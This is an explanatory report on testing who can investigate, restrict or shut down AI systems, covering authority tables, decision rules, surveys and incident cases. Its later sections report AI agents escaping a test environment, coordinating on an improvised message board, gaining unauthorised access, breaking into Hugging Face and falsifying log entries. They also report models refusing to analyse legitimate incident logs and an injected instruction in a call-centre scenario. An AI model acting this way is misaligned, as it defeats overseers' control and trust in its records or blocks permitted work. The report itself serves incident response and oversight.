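# Testing the Response Path for AI Incidents: Who Can Investigate, Restrict, Revoke or Shut Down a System

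## What the response path is and how often it is tested

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or comes close to causing it, whether or not anyone attacked the system. The response path is the series of steps that follows: noticing the harm, investigating it, deciding what to do, acting on the system, putting things right for the people harmed, and then either returning the system to service safely or retiring it. Benefits offices, hospitals, banks and employers use AI systems in decisions about people, so each needs a response path. Many have written one down, but far fewer have tested it.

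Organisations disagree about what counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, and the EU's AI Act centre their definitions on harm that has already happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, also includes near misses. The wider definition is more useful for studying response because a near miss should set off the same alarms and phone calls as a disaster.

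### The six steps

An invented case shows how the steps fit together. A city benefits office buys a fraud-detection model from a software company. The model scores every claim, and the office holds payment on any that scores above a set level. After a routine update, the model starts flagging claims from people with irregular working hours, most of whom are honest.

1. Notice. A welfare adviser meets a third client in one week with the same unexplained hold and phones the office. Someone there has to recognise a possible fault in the model, and not just a run of difficult claims.
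2. Investigate. Staff compare the flagged claims with those from before the update and ask the company what it changed. They need records for this, and the company may hold most of them.
3. Decide. Someone with the right to do so chooses whether to leave the model running, limit it or stop it. Stopping has a price too, since unchecked claims pile up.
4. Act. Engineers carry out the decision. They might apply a restriction, so that a flag only advises a caseworker and no longer holds money. They might revoke the model's access to the payment system, roll the model back to last month's version, or shut it down. Meanwhile the office needs a fallback, meaning another way to do the model's work, such as checking claims by hand.
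5. Remedy. The office pays the money it withheld, corrects its records and tells people what happened. Switching off the model does none of this.
6. Restore. The office puts a repaired model back into use once it meets conditions that someone has set, or drops it.

The software company is the developer, which builds the system (EU law calls it the provider). The benefits office is the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. The claimants are affected persons, because the model helps decide something about them even though they never use it. An outside regulator may have the power to order changes.

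Developers and deployers can take different actions in an incident. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for work across the field, deployers disable the affected application and coordinate with the developer, while developers retrain the model, revoke access to it or return to an earlier version known to be safe. The benefits office can therefore stop using the model in an afternoon but still be unable to repair it. When AI comes built into business software, who can stop it is also open to dispute. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to shut it off.

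IT departments already follow a well-known incident plan with stages for preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned. IAPP's *AI incident response plans*, an article from a professional body for privacy staff, adapts those stages to AI. The technical work carries over well. The authority to order a stop has no stage of its own, though IAPP lists it among the things staff should know in advance. In the recovery stage, staff harden the repaired model and measure its performance before putting it back into use, which does not help a claimant who has missed a month's rent.

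### Authority and ability

Authority is the recognised right to order an action, and ability is the technical means to carry it out. An organisation can have either without the other.

Stopping an AI system takes both the authority to order a stop and the technical ability to carry it out. Suppose the technician on duty at the benefits office can disable the model with one command, but only the director may approve it, and she is on a plane. Nobody available has the authority. Even if she were at her desk and ordered a stop, the office would lack the ability if the model ran on the company's servers and the contract gave the office no way to cut it off from payments. Authority and ability need separate tests, because a good result on one is no evidence about the other. To test authority, an examiner gives a scenario to whoever is on duty and watches whether that person knows who may act,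 can reach them, and gets obeyed. To test ability, engineers operate the actual control, on the live system or a faithful copy, and time it.

According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), the US government told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

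Perez, a law professor, also tried to count how often each element is missing. Two language models from rival companies independently coded reports in the AI Incident Database, and Perez settled their disagreements under rules fixed in advance. In 972 of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, or about 80 percent, the system was not stopped while the harm was under way. A stop was possible in principle in 632 of those 972, but 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. Technology was more often the missing element in cases of physical harm, where authority was missing in only 20 percent, and in cases involving systems that act over many steps with little supervision, where authority was missing in 14 percent.

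The 506 to 126 split is a rough guide. The database lists things that went wrong, so it seldom includes a stop that prevented harm. The two coding models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent of incidents, and Perez resolved the rest. One coding rule also classed deepfakes and similar content as gaps in authority, and Perez concedes that a reader who doubts that rule would count many of these cases as technical. Even so, the split makes it hard to believe that better switches alone would fix most response paths.

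In the other 340 incidents, a stop was available and nobody used it. Perez illustrates this failure with an accident that did not involve AI. In February 2026, a man fell and became caught in an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though any of them could have reached it and was allowed to use it. He died ten days later. Only an exercise with people in it would have revealed this weakness, since a chart of who may give which orders and a check of the button would both have missed it.

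### Harm without an alarm

Conventional IT response usually starts with a signal, such as a server crash, a rising error rate or a login from an unexpected country. An AI system can do harm while all these signals stay normal. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a study of software that serves language models from several providers, separates loud failures from silent ones. In a silent failure, the system returns the standard success code and passes every health check but delivers wrong results. Engineers repair loud failures because monitoring catches them, while silent failures persist.

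In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) examined 36 incidents drawn from public records such as court documents and company post-mortems, and classified 53 percent as silent, meaning that people found them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, often weeks or months later. In one example, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, although no such policy existed. No component of the system compared the chatbot's answers with the airline's real rules, so the error went undetected until the passenger's complaint reached a tribunal. The sample is small, one independent researcher assembled it, and Bajaj treats some classes of failure as silent by definition, which may raise the share. Sidhu and colleagues cite supporting evidence from generative AI cloud services, where one analysis found that people, rather than automated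 monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

Some harm is invisible in any single decision. Suppose the benefits office has 20 caseworkers who each handle 20 claims a week, and the update raises wrong flags from 2 percent of claims to 5 percent. Each caseworker goes from one wrong flag every two or three weeks to about one a week, and more than a third of them will still see none in a given week (0.95^20 is about 0.36). The weekly total across the office rises from 8 to 20, but staff can see that increase only if someone combines the cases and knows which flags were wrong. Claimants often know about the errors first, and Sidhu and colleagues observe that detecting diffuse harms like this one can depend entirely on reports from the people affected.

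*SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, lists models, data, prompts, outputs, tool permissions and even decision authority among the things incident response must cover. It also calls for a manual fallback and coordination with vendors. Practitioners say they lack guidance on the first step, monitoring for incidents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after release, and NIST (2026) records repeated calls for more help, including with this step.

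### What NIST recommends

NIST also publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that it is now revising. Two of its provisions, both in the part called Manage, deal directly with the response path.

Under MANAGE 2.4 of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation should have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. It should also assign responsibility for using these mechanisms, and the people responsible should understand that this is their job. An organisation that can shut a system down but has not assigned anyone to do so meets only part of the provision.

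The *Manage* chapter of the framework's companion Playbook, also from NIST, uses "supersede" to mean bypass. It lists situations in which to bypass or deactivate all or part of a system, such as when the risk exceeds what the organisation has agreed to tolerate or when monitoring detects an approaching danger that nobody can fix in time. It suggests setting thresholds for such action beforehand, planning backup systems, preserving material for later investigation, and writing criteria for redeployment.

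MANAGE 4.1 says that plans for monitoring a system after release should include ways to gather input from users, along with appeal and override, decommissioning, incident response, recovery and change management. An appeal here is an affected person's request that someone with the power to change a decision review it. Including appeals matters because the plan then covers people affected by decisions, such as benefits claimants, as well as engineers.

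Neither provision sets a time limit or describes a rehearsal. NIST mentions response times as a safety measure elsewhere in the framework, and the Playbook suggests that organisations verify their procedures for deactivating systems, without describing how. An organisation could believe in good faith that it meets both provisions without ever having switched a system off.

### What professionals report about their own organisations

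ISACA, a professional association for people who work in IT audit, security, governance and privacy, surveyed more than 3,400 such professionals worldwide for its 2026 AI Pulse Poll (ISACA, 2026). When asked how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 56 percent said they did not know. Another 32 percent believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7 percent thought it would take longer.

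ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* (2026) reports that only 12 percent of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. A further 39 percent did not know whether a documented process existed, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). In the same poll, 38 percent said their organisation had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28 percent a year earlier. Such policies are therefore about three times as common as regularly tested processes for shutdown or override.

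Accountability was just as unclear. When ISACA asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error, 28 percent named the board or executives, 18 percent the chief information or technology officer, and 13 percent the chief information security officer. One in five did not know. Forty-three percent had high confidence that their organisation could investigate a serious incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, while 27 percent had little or none. "High" somewhat overstates their confidence, because ISACA (2026) elsewhere describes the 43 percent as "completely or fairly confident". Among the 681 European respondents, whose answers ISACA (2026) published separately, only 11 percent were completely confident.

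The 32 percent who said a system could be halted within an hour were reporting a belief, not a timed result, and the poll's own figures give some reason to doubt it. If the same people answered both questions, at most 12 percent of respondents could have both held that belief and had a regularly tested process. At least 20 percent of all respondents therefore held it without knowing of any regular testing. The 56 percent who did not know the halt time may include auditors whose engineering colleagues do know it. Still, the respondents work in control and risk, and some of them would presumably be on the call during a real incident.

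The respondents are also individuals, and several may work for the same employer, so 12 percent of respondents does not mean 12 percent of organisations. They chose to answer a poll by an association that sells training and credentials in AI governance. ISACA's *The AI Reality* (2024) gave a margin of error of 2 percentage points for the 2024 edition, an online poll with 3,270 responses. That margin accounts for chance in a random sample, but not for differences between people who answered and people who did not.

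ISACA's halt-time question concerned security incidents, so it does not cover the benefits office case, where nobody broke in. The delay that matters to a claimant is the whole stop time, from the first harmful act to the moment the system can no longer act. It consists of detection, acknowledgement, decision and execution. Someone who answers "within 60 minutes" is probably thinking only of decision and execution, but at the benefits office detection alone could take weeks.

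## Who holds the authority to act

Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Cybersecurity Staff Don’t Know How Fast They Could Stop a Cyber-Attack* attributes part of the uncertainty about halt times in ISACA's poll to confusion over who is responsible for AI systems. Staff at the benefits office could easily spend longer working out who can decide to stop the model than engineers would need to stop it. An authority table removes that delay by listing, for each action the office might take, who may order it, who carries it out, who must be told, who stands in out of hours and who may reverse it.

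### Drawing up the table

The office should start from its controls rather than its organisation chart. Engineers list everything they can do to the system in a table, with one action per row. The director, who initially holds these powers, delegates each one in writing to a role, and the office adds the name and phone number of the person currently in that role. Someone then checks every row against the vendor's contract, because the director cannot delegate a power the office never had.

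Here is how the table might look for the benefits office, which runs a software company's fraud model.

| Action | Who may order it | Who carries it out | Who must hear of it | Out-of-hours stand-in | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation | Any team leader | Quality team, with the company's records | Head of benefits; company's incident desk | On-call manager | Head of benefits, with written reasons |
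| Restrict: flags only advise caseworkers | Duty manager | Office IT | Caseworkers; head of benefits; company | On-call manager | Head of benefits |
| Revoke: cut the model off from payments | Duty manager | Payments administrator | Finance; head of benefits; company | On-call manager; on-call administrator | Head of benefits |
| Roll back to last month's version | Head of benefits, by a demand under the contract | Company's engineers | Office IT; quality team | On-call manager; company's on-call engineer | Head of benefits |
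| Shut down: send the model no more claims | Duty manager | Office IT | Director; caseworkers; company | On-call manager | Head of benefits, by ordering a restore |
| Restore | Head of benefits, on the quality team's written advice | Office IT and the company | Director; caseworkers; local welfare advisers | Nobody: it waits for office hours | Duty manager, by stopping the model again |

The duty manager may order most of the actions that limit harm but cannot return the model to service. Rolling back is the weakest row in the table because the office can only demand it, and the company's engineers have to do it. The response would stall wherever a cell is empty or names a committee that nobody knows how to convene at night.

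Public documents from two leading developers do not give this detail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes response teams that investigate incidents and contain them if necessary, but it does not identify who may order a restriction or a shutdown, though it lists seven offices and officers who may propose changes to the framework itself. OpenAI's separate incident response plan may identify who holds that authority. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic half marks for its escalation procedures because the company's policy at the time promised to develop procedures and described several responses only in general terms.

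### One person, two people, a board or a machine

The fastest arrangement that relies on people is to give a single on-call person authority in advance. *AI Sandbox* (2026), a technical report on a shared platform for AI projects, describes the kind of rota this needs. Staff are on call around the clock for the most severe of four grades of incident, and responders can isolate one project, revoke its keys or restore an earlier software image. Isolating a single project limits the damage if the decision is wrong, which is the best argument for letting one person make it. That person may still misjudge the evidence or obey an impostor on the phone, so the arrangement suits actions that are easy to undo.

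Two-person approval guards against such errors, but the response fails if either person can't act. Suppose there is a 65 percent chance that a manager phoned at a random hour can be reached, knows about the power and can log in. The office can then act 42 percent of the time if it needs both of two managers (0.65 × 0.65), and 88 percent of the time if either will do (1 − 0.35 × 0.35). Both figures assume that the two managers fail independently, which would not hold in a phone outage. OpenAI lists multi-party approval among its protections for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The rule makes sense there because delay does little harm and nobody can recall a stolen copy. In an emergency stop, delay is the main danger, so the office would do better to reserve two-person approval for restoring the model or deleting its records.

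Executives and boards can weigh how a stop would affect the whole organisation, and a board committee can be independent of the managers who launched the product. OpenAI has a four-member safety panel with the authority to halt releases, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. Kolter, who chairs the panel, declined to say whether it had ever halted one, so outsiders cannot judge how the power works in practice. Waiting days for a committee may be workable for a product release, but it is often too slow for a tenant whose payment is on hold. A board is more useful before an incident, when it can set the limits within which the on-call person acts.

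An automatic trigger can stop a system without waiting for a person. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that either a researcher or a monitoring system can order a job to end in OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI has not published how many false alerts have led to stops. Triggers respond only to what they measure, so they would miss the silent failures that an office learns about from a welfare adviser. In *AgentSOC* (2026), a design for automating security work, software carries out low-impact responses by itself and sends high-impact ones to an analyst. The authority table should name the person who decides which responses count as low-impact, because whoever sets a trigger's threshold in effect orders every stop it causes.

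### Why restarting needs a different authority

Stopping work by mistake usually wastes some hours, but a mistaken restart resumes the harm after people have relaxed. US rules for offshore oil and gas work give the two decisions to different people. Everyone has the authority to stop work in imminent danger, as the training site OSHAcademy explains, and anyone who receives notice to stop must comply immediately, according to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile. Before work resumes, the individual with "ultimate work authority" on the facility must determine that the danger is absent or has passed, and the decision must be put in writing as soon as practicable, according to the same regulation in FindLaw's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*.

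The benefits office has another reason to put different people in charge of stopping and restarting the model. A manager who ordered a stop may want to keep the model off to prove the decision right, or switch it back on early because colleagues are complaining about the backlog. Someone else, following written conditions, is less likely to be tempted to do either.

The offshore rule applies only partly to caseworkers. A rig worker can often see or smell the danger, but a caseworker looking at one flagged claim cannot see that the error rate has doubled. If every caseworker could shut down the model, many shutdowns would be guesses. It would be safer to let every caseworker release a doubtful hold on a claim they are handling and ask a team leader for an investigation.

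### When to stop and when to wait

Whoever is on call needs a way to decide whether to stop a system when the alarm may be false. A simple rule is to stop it when p × H is greater than C. Here p is the probability that the alarm is real, H is the extra harm to expect from waiting if it is, and C is the harm an unnecessary stop would cause. H covers only the harm added during the wait, such as the week an investigation would take.

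If the update at the benefits office is faulty, it adds 12 wrong holds a week. Suppose each one does $500 of harm through late rent, borrowing and staff time, so H for one week is $6,000. If a week's shutdown costs $2,400 in overtime for checking claims by hand, shutting the model down is better than leaving it running when p exceeds 0.4 (2,400 ÷ 6,000).

The office can also take the cheaper step of restricting the model to advising caseworkers. This might cost $600 in extra checks and prevent only two-thirds of the harm, because some caseworkers will still trust a bad flag. The expected cost of each choice is the cost of the action plus p times the harm it doesn't prevent.

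| Choice | Cost of the action | Remaining harm if the fault is real | Expected cost at p = 0.05 | At p = 0.3 | At p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave running | $0 | $6,000 | $300 | $1,800 | $5,700 |
| Restrict | $600 | $2,000 | $700 | $1,200 | $2,500 |
| Shut down | $2,400 | $0 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |

On these numbers, the office should leave the model alone while p is below 0.15, restrict it between 0.15 and 0.9, and shut it down above 0.9. An organisation whose only control is a full shutdown has to wait for much stronger evidence before acting.

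The simple rule is slightly biased towards waiting. If the fault is real, the office will probably have to pay for hand-checking eventually, so stopping early wastes money only if the alarm is false. With this included, a shutdown beats doing nothing once the probability of a real fault exceeds about 0.29 (2,400 ÷ 8,400), rather than 0.4.

A bigger distortion arises when the manager counts only the office's losses. Suppose only $100 of each $500 falls on the office, as staff time, and claimants bear the rest. The manager will then put H at $1,200 and never pay $2,400 to shut the model down, however certain the fault. The director should therefore set H in advance and include the claimants' losses.

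Early stopping makes false alarms more disruptive because each one interrupts work, and the people who raise them may learn to keep quiet. At p = 0.2, restricting the model is the office's best choice, yet four out of five such restrictions will prove unnecessary. A manager who made five of these correct decisions would probably have four apparent mistakes on record. False alarms make up a larger share of alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a fault is present in 2 percent of weeks, and a monitor catches 90 percent of faults but also raises an alarm in 10 percent of healthy weeks. Only about 16 percent of its alarms will be real (0.018 ÷ 0.116), which is barely enough to justify a restriction.

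This is a good reason to make stops less disruptive and to count all the harm false ones do, including staff losing trust in alarms, but not to wait until the fault is certain. The office can look for a second sign before it takes a bigger step. If a cluster of complaints from one adviser is five times as likely with a fault as without one, it raises p from 16 to about 48 percent. Senior managers can judge a stop by what the person who ordered it knew at the time. They can also set a time limit for resolving doubt. OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

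### What each company in the chain can switch off

The benefits office can stop sending claims to the model, disconnect it from payments and tell caseworkers to ignore its flags, but only the software company can repair the model or stop it for other customers. *AI Security Priorities* says the developer can also isolate the servers that answer requests, freeze further training on customers' data and restrict what an AI agent may do. But the company may not be able to see the office's payment holds, so it depends on the office to report problems.

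A cloud host, which rents out the computers, has the least precise controls. It can suspend an account or turn off machines, but this may also take down records and unrelated services. It cannot tell a fair flag from an unfair one. Its customer is the software company, not the benefits office, so it probably wouldn't act on a call from the office's duty manager. Each of these companies can also stop the service even when the office wants to keep it. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 put every customer using them in that position.

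The contract has to close these gaps before an incident. It must let the office suspend use at once, without first proving a fault or incurring a penalty. It must also provide an emergency number that someone answers whenever the model is running, set a deadline for rollbacks, and require the company to keep the previous version long enough to return to it. Because an update caused the trouble in this example, the company should also give notice of updates. It should preserve records once the office reports an incident, take part in tests, and, where possible, warn the office before switching anything off. Each side should list the roles whose orders the other will follow. Otherwise, an engineer at the company may spend the first hour checking the caller's authority.

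*AI Security Priorities* similarly calls for "clearly defined authority to take disruptive actions" and for clear handoffs between developers, platforms and deployers. The leaders from industry, government and civil society whose views shaped the agenda ranked incident response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important areas. They evidently considered playbooks inexpensive and worthwhile, but less important than deterring theft by foreign governments.

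Japan's government-backed AI Safety Institute deals with the same chain of companies in its AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS) framework. The institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) assesses a system on observability, or how well staff can see what it is doing and why, and controllability, or how precisely they can contain it. Staff who can control a system but not observe it tend to shut down too much because they cannot tell which part is at fault. The AI-IRS remedy is to record how models, data and outside services depend on one another, so that responders can isolate one faulty database and leave the rest running.

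One of the book's invented scenarios shows why the contract matters. An attacker plants an instruction in the documents that a call centre's AI consults, and the AI starts telling every customer that returns are free. The model's developer replies that the model is working normally. The company that adapted the model finds nothing wrong in its training logs. Unable to establish who is responsible, the call centre uses its authority to suspend the AI, but it cannot make the other two companies find the cause.

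AI-IRS would also give part of the decision to software. An "AI as an Incident Judge" would infer the cause and choose the smallest sufficient containment, and in another scenario the response ends before any human intervenes. Such a system could act far faster than a duty manager, but the authority table would still need to include a person with the authority to set its limits and overrule it. The book covers how the judge would reason in more detail than who that person should be.

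The same gap appears in the book's appendix, a confirmation flow for a chief AI officer. Its five yes-or-no questions ask whether the officer understands how AI risks affect the business, recognises the need for monitoring and control, understands the value of working across the supply chain, recognises the need for resources, and has envisioned a response posture. An officer could answer yes to all five without knowing who may stop a system. The institute's shorter *Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026) does describe the work as a way to raise awareness, not as a list of best practices. The flow would still be much more useful with a sixth question asking for the name and phone number of the person who may stop each system.

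### New York's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners with city rules. *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023) describes the chatbot as a pilot and credits the launch to Mayor Eric Adams and Kevin Kim, the commissioner of Small Business Services. Five months later, reporters found that it was advising businesses to break the law. It said businesses could take a share of workers' tips and refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (The Markup, 2024) reports that at least one business owner had already noticed errors and told a trade group.

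Several people could have withdrawn the chatbot. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation had built it, and the mayor oversaw both that office and Small Business Services. The City of New York's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022* describes the technology office as managing technology procurement for the business site and Small Business Services as supporting its content, but does not include taking the chatbot down in either role. Microsoft, whose cloud service the chatbot used, presumably had the technical means to cut it off, but a host has little reason to judge a city's legal advice.

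Mayor Adams chose to keep the chatbot. He conceded that its answers were "wrong in some areas" but promised to fix them, according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The city added a warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. When reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). Engadget's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024) reported that the technology office defended the tool by pointing to its disclaimers and to the thousands of people who had received accurate answers.

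The city adjusted the chatbot's instructions in April 2024 and moved it to newer models in May and June. In March 2025, however, the technology office widened its scope from business questions to city services in general. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot still gave inconsistent answers to identical questions. The office put accuracy above 95 percent, but the auditors recalculated it for August 2025 and got between 84.8 and 92.7 percent. Even at 95 percent, the chatbot would have given wrong answers to about 110 of the roughly 2,200 questions it received in July and August. Officials told the auditors they had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing.

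New York City's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, ended the chatbot. In January 2026 he called it "functionally unusable" and cited it as an example of wasted money, putting its cost at around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the press reports and suggested cutting it to save money. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot was gone by 4 February and that its page sent visitors to the city's main website. The shutdown came about 22 months after the first report.

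The stop-or-wait rule suggests that the city should at least have restricted the chatbot much sooner. Once the mayor had admitted the errors, p was close to 1, and only the sizes of H and C remained in question. C was probably small, since the city already published the same rules on its own web pages. The city appears to have restricted the chatbot by narrowing the range of questions it would answer, but the wrong answers continued. The officials with the power to withdraw it had also launched it and praised it in public, so a withdrawal would have hurt them in a way that the harm to business owners did not. One case cannot establish how often this happens, but it is a reason to give the power to stop a system to someone who did not launch it, with a written threshold for using it.

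### Testing whether the named people can act

The simplest test of an authority table is to phone the people in it without warning. The caller picks times at random across the week, so about three-quarters of the calls fall outside a 40-hour working week. The caller dials only the number listed, because looking up a better one would hide errors in the table.

The caller checks three things in order.

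1. Does the person answer, or call back within a set time such as 15 minutes?
2. Does the person know that the power is theirs? The caller describes a fault and asks what the person would do and whose permission they would need. "I'd have to check with the director" is a failure if the table gives the decision to the person on the phone.
3. Do the person's credentials work? Whoever carries out the action logs in to the real control and stops one step short of confirming. For someone who only gives orders, the caller checks that the engineer on duty would recognise and accept the instruction.

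Each result needs its own record because each kind of failure needs a different fix. A missed call suggests a problem with the rota, a wrong answer suggests poor delegation or training, and a failed login is a problem for the IT department. Small weaknesses also compound, so if 90 percent of people answer, 80 percent of those know their powers, and 90 percent of those can log in, the whole chain works about 65 percent of the time.

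The caller should test the stand-ins separately. The caller should also phone the vendor's emergency line and ask whether the engineer who answers would accept a rollback order from the office's on-call manager. Tests should follow any change of staff, phone system, login method or contract. Even if 20 random calls in a row succeed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14 percent, because at that rate 20 straight successes would still occur about 5 percent of the time (0.86^20 is about 0.05).

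## Who can investigate, and whether findings reach those who decide

An unannounced phone call tests whether the duty manager can act once someone has reported a fault. In a real incident, somebody first has to find the fault, work out what it means and tell the duty manager. At the benefits office, the welfare adviser's call about three unexplained holds could easily end up as just an entry in a complaints log. At OpenAI in 2026, staff similarly saw a warning sign in late May, but the company did not realise until 20 July that its models had broken into another company's servers.

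### What an investigator needs

The office's quality team must be able to open a case without permission from the people whose work is in question. Under the authority table, any team leader can open one, which is about right because an investigation takes few resources and doesn't delay payments.

Next, the team needs records showing, for each flagged claim, what data the model received, what score it gave, which version was running, what threshold applied and what the caseworker did. It also needs the old version of the model, because running the same claims through both versions is the quickest way to find out whether the update caused the extra flags. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, wants outside experts to have similar access, so that they can run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,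 METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

Records rarely show why someone thought a setting was safe, so the team must also be able to question staff, including the vendor's. It also needs tools that work on the evidence. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, two of Anthropic's models refused to analyse its logs because the logs contained real attack commands, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 instead, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. An organisation that plans to use AI to read its logs should test it on realistic logs beforehand.

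The people who built or bought the model know it best, but they also have the most to lose if it turns out to be faulty. They should explain the system to the investigators but should not draw the conclusions themselves. The investigators should report directly to someone who can restrict or stop the model. If their findings go first to the manager who championed the model, that manager can delay or withhold them.

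### How OpenAI's warnings went astray

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when some of the AI agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describe a series of earlier signs.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. They took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. The leaders responsible for that response did not know about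 the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's responders to begin halting the tests. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. The two companies worked out from this and other matches that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

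Better alarms alone would probably not have prevented the break-in. The monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks beforehand, and people investigated it, but their findings did not reach the leaders who handled the outage eight days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as both missing warning signs and failing to act on them.

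Separate signs can look minor until someone puts them together. Suppose the chance of a serious loss of containment was 5 percent before three signs appeared, and each sign was three times as likely if containment had failed. Someone who knew about one sign would put the chance at about 14 percent, someone who knew about two at 32 percent, and someone who knew about all three at 59 percent. These numbers are invented and treat the signs as independent, but they show how three groups that each knew about one sign could all reasonably decide to carry on when someone who knew about all three would have stopped.

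The June decision may look worse in hindsight than it was. Judging it fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI published two slightly different assessments on the same day. Its technical report says early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post says they "should have".

The technical report's timestamps show roughly how long it took to stop the tests. The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face early on 11 July. The alert that led to the stop came more than eight days later, and responders began ending the tests about five and a half hours after that. Detection therefore took more than 95 percent of the time between the first extraction and the response. The stop came too late to help Hugging Face, because the intrusion had ended around 13 July. Many of the agents had stopped running on 12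 July, for reasons that METR could not establish.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It has also promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. These rules address the failure on 27 June more directly than the monitoring does. But OpenAI already had an incident response plan, and its governance framework lists employee reports as one way incidents can be discovered. Only a test can show whether an employee's report now reaches someone who will act on it.

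### Containing harm without losing the evidence

The quickest way to contain an incident is often to wipe the affected system and rebuild it, which can destroy the records that would explain what happened. OpenAI preserved the affected service's storage on 5 July before rebuilding it. The rebuild also cleared the message board. The messages presumably survived in the stored copy, but anyone examining the rebuilt service would not have found them. By 8 July the agents had built a new board. Saved evidence helps with the immediate decision only if someone reads it before the system restarts.

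It is safer to isolate the system, copy its contents and then clean it. Isolation cuts the system's connections but leaves its contents alone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did this when its own tests went wrong in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, staff ended the tests and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of an alert, then spent days reviewing all 122 test runs.

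The benefits office could do even better by stopping the fraud model from holding payments while letting it score claims in the background, where the scores affect nobody. This would protect claimants and still let the quality team collect evidence about the fault. Before any rollback, the office should save the model's current version, its settings and a list of the claims it has flagged.

How long staff should spend copying records depends on how fast the harm is growing. The faulty update causes 12 extra wrong holds in a 40-hour week, so an hour of copying would allow about 0.3 more. That is acceptable, especially as the office can release those holds later. If a system were giving patients dangerous doses, staff should stop it immediately and accept that some evidence may be lost.

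Investigators also need records they can trust. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents had successfully falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, always on a small scale. An AI system that can alter its own logs can mislead investigators, so the logs should be stored where the system cannot change them.

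### Who grants access and who controls publication

An investigator's independence depends largely on who can refuse it access and who can stop it from publishing. The table compares five kinds of investigator, mostly using the incidents of summer 2026.

| Investigator | Example | Who grants access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | OpenAI's security responders | The company's managers | The company |
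| Hired adviser | CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm | The company that hires it | Usually the company |
| Independent evaluator | METR and Redwood Research | The company, by agreement | The evaluator, subject to the company's redactions |
| Public institute | The UK AI Security Institute, on its own tests | The institute for its own records; developers for theirs | The institute |
| Regulator | California's Attorney General | The law, through subpoenas and courts | The regulator and the courts |

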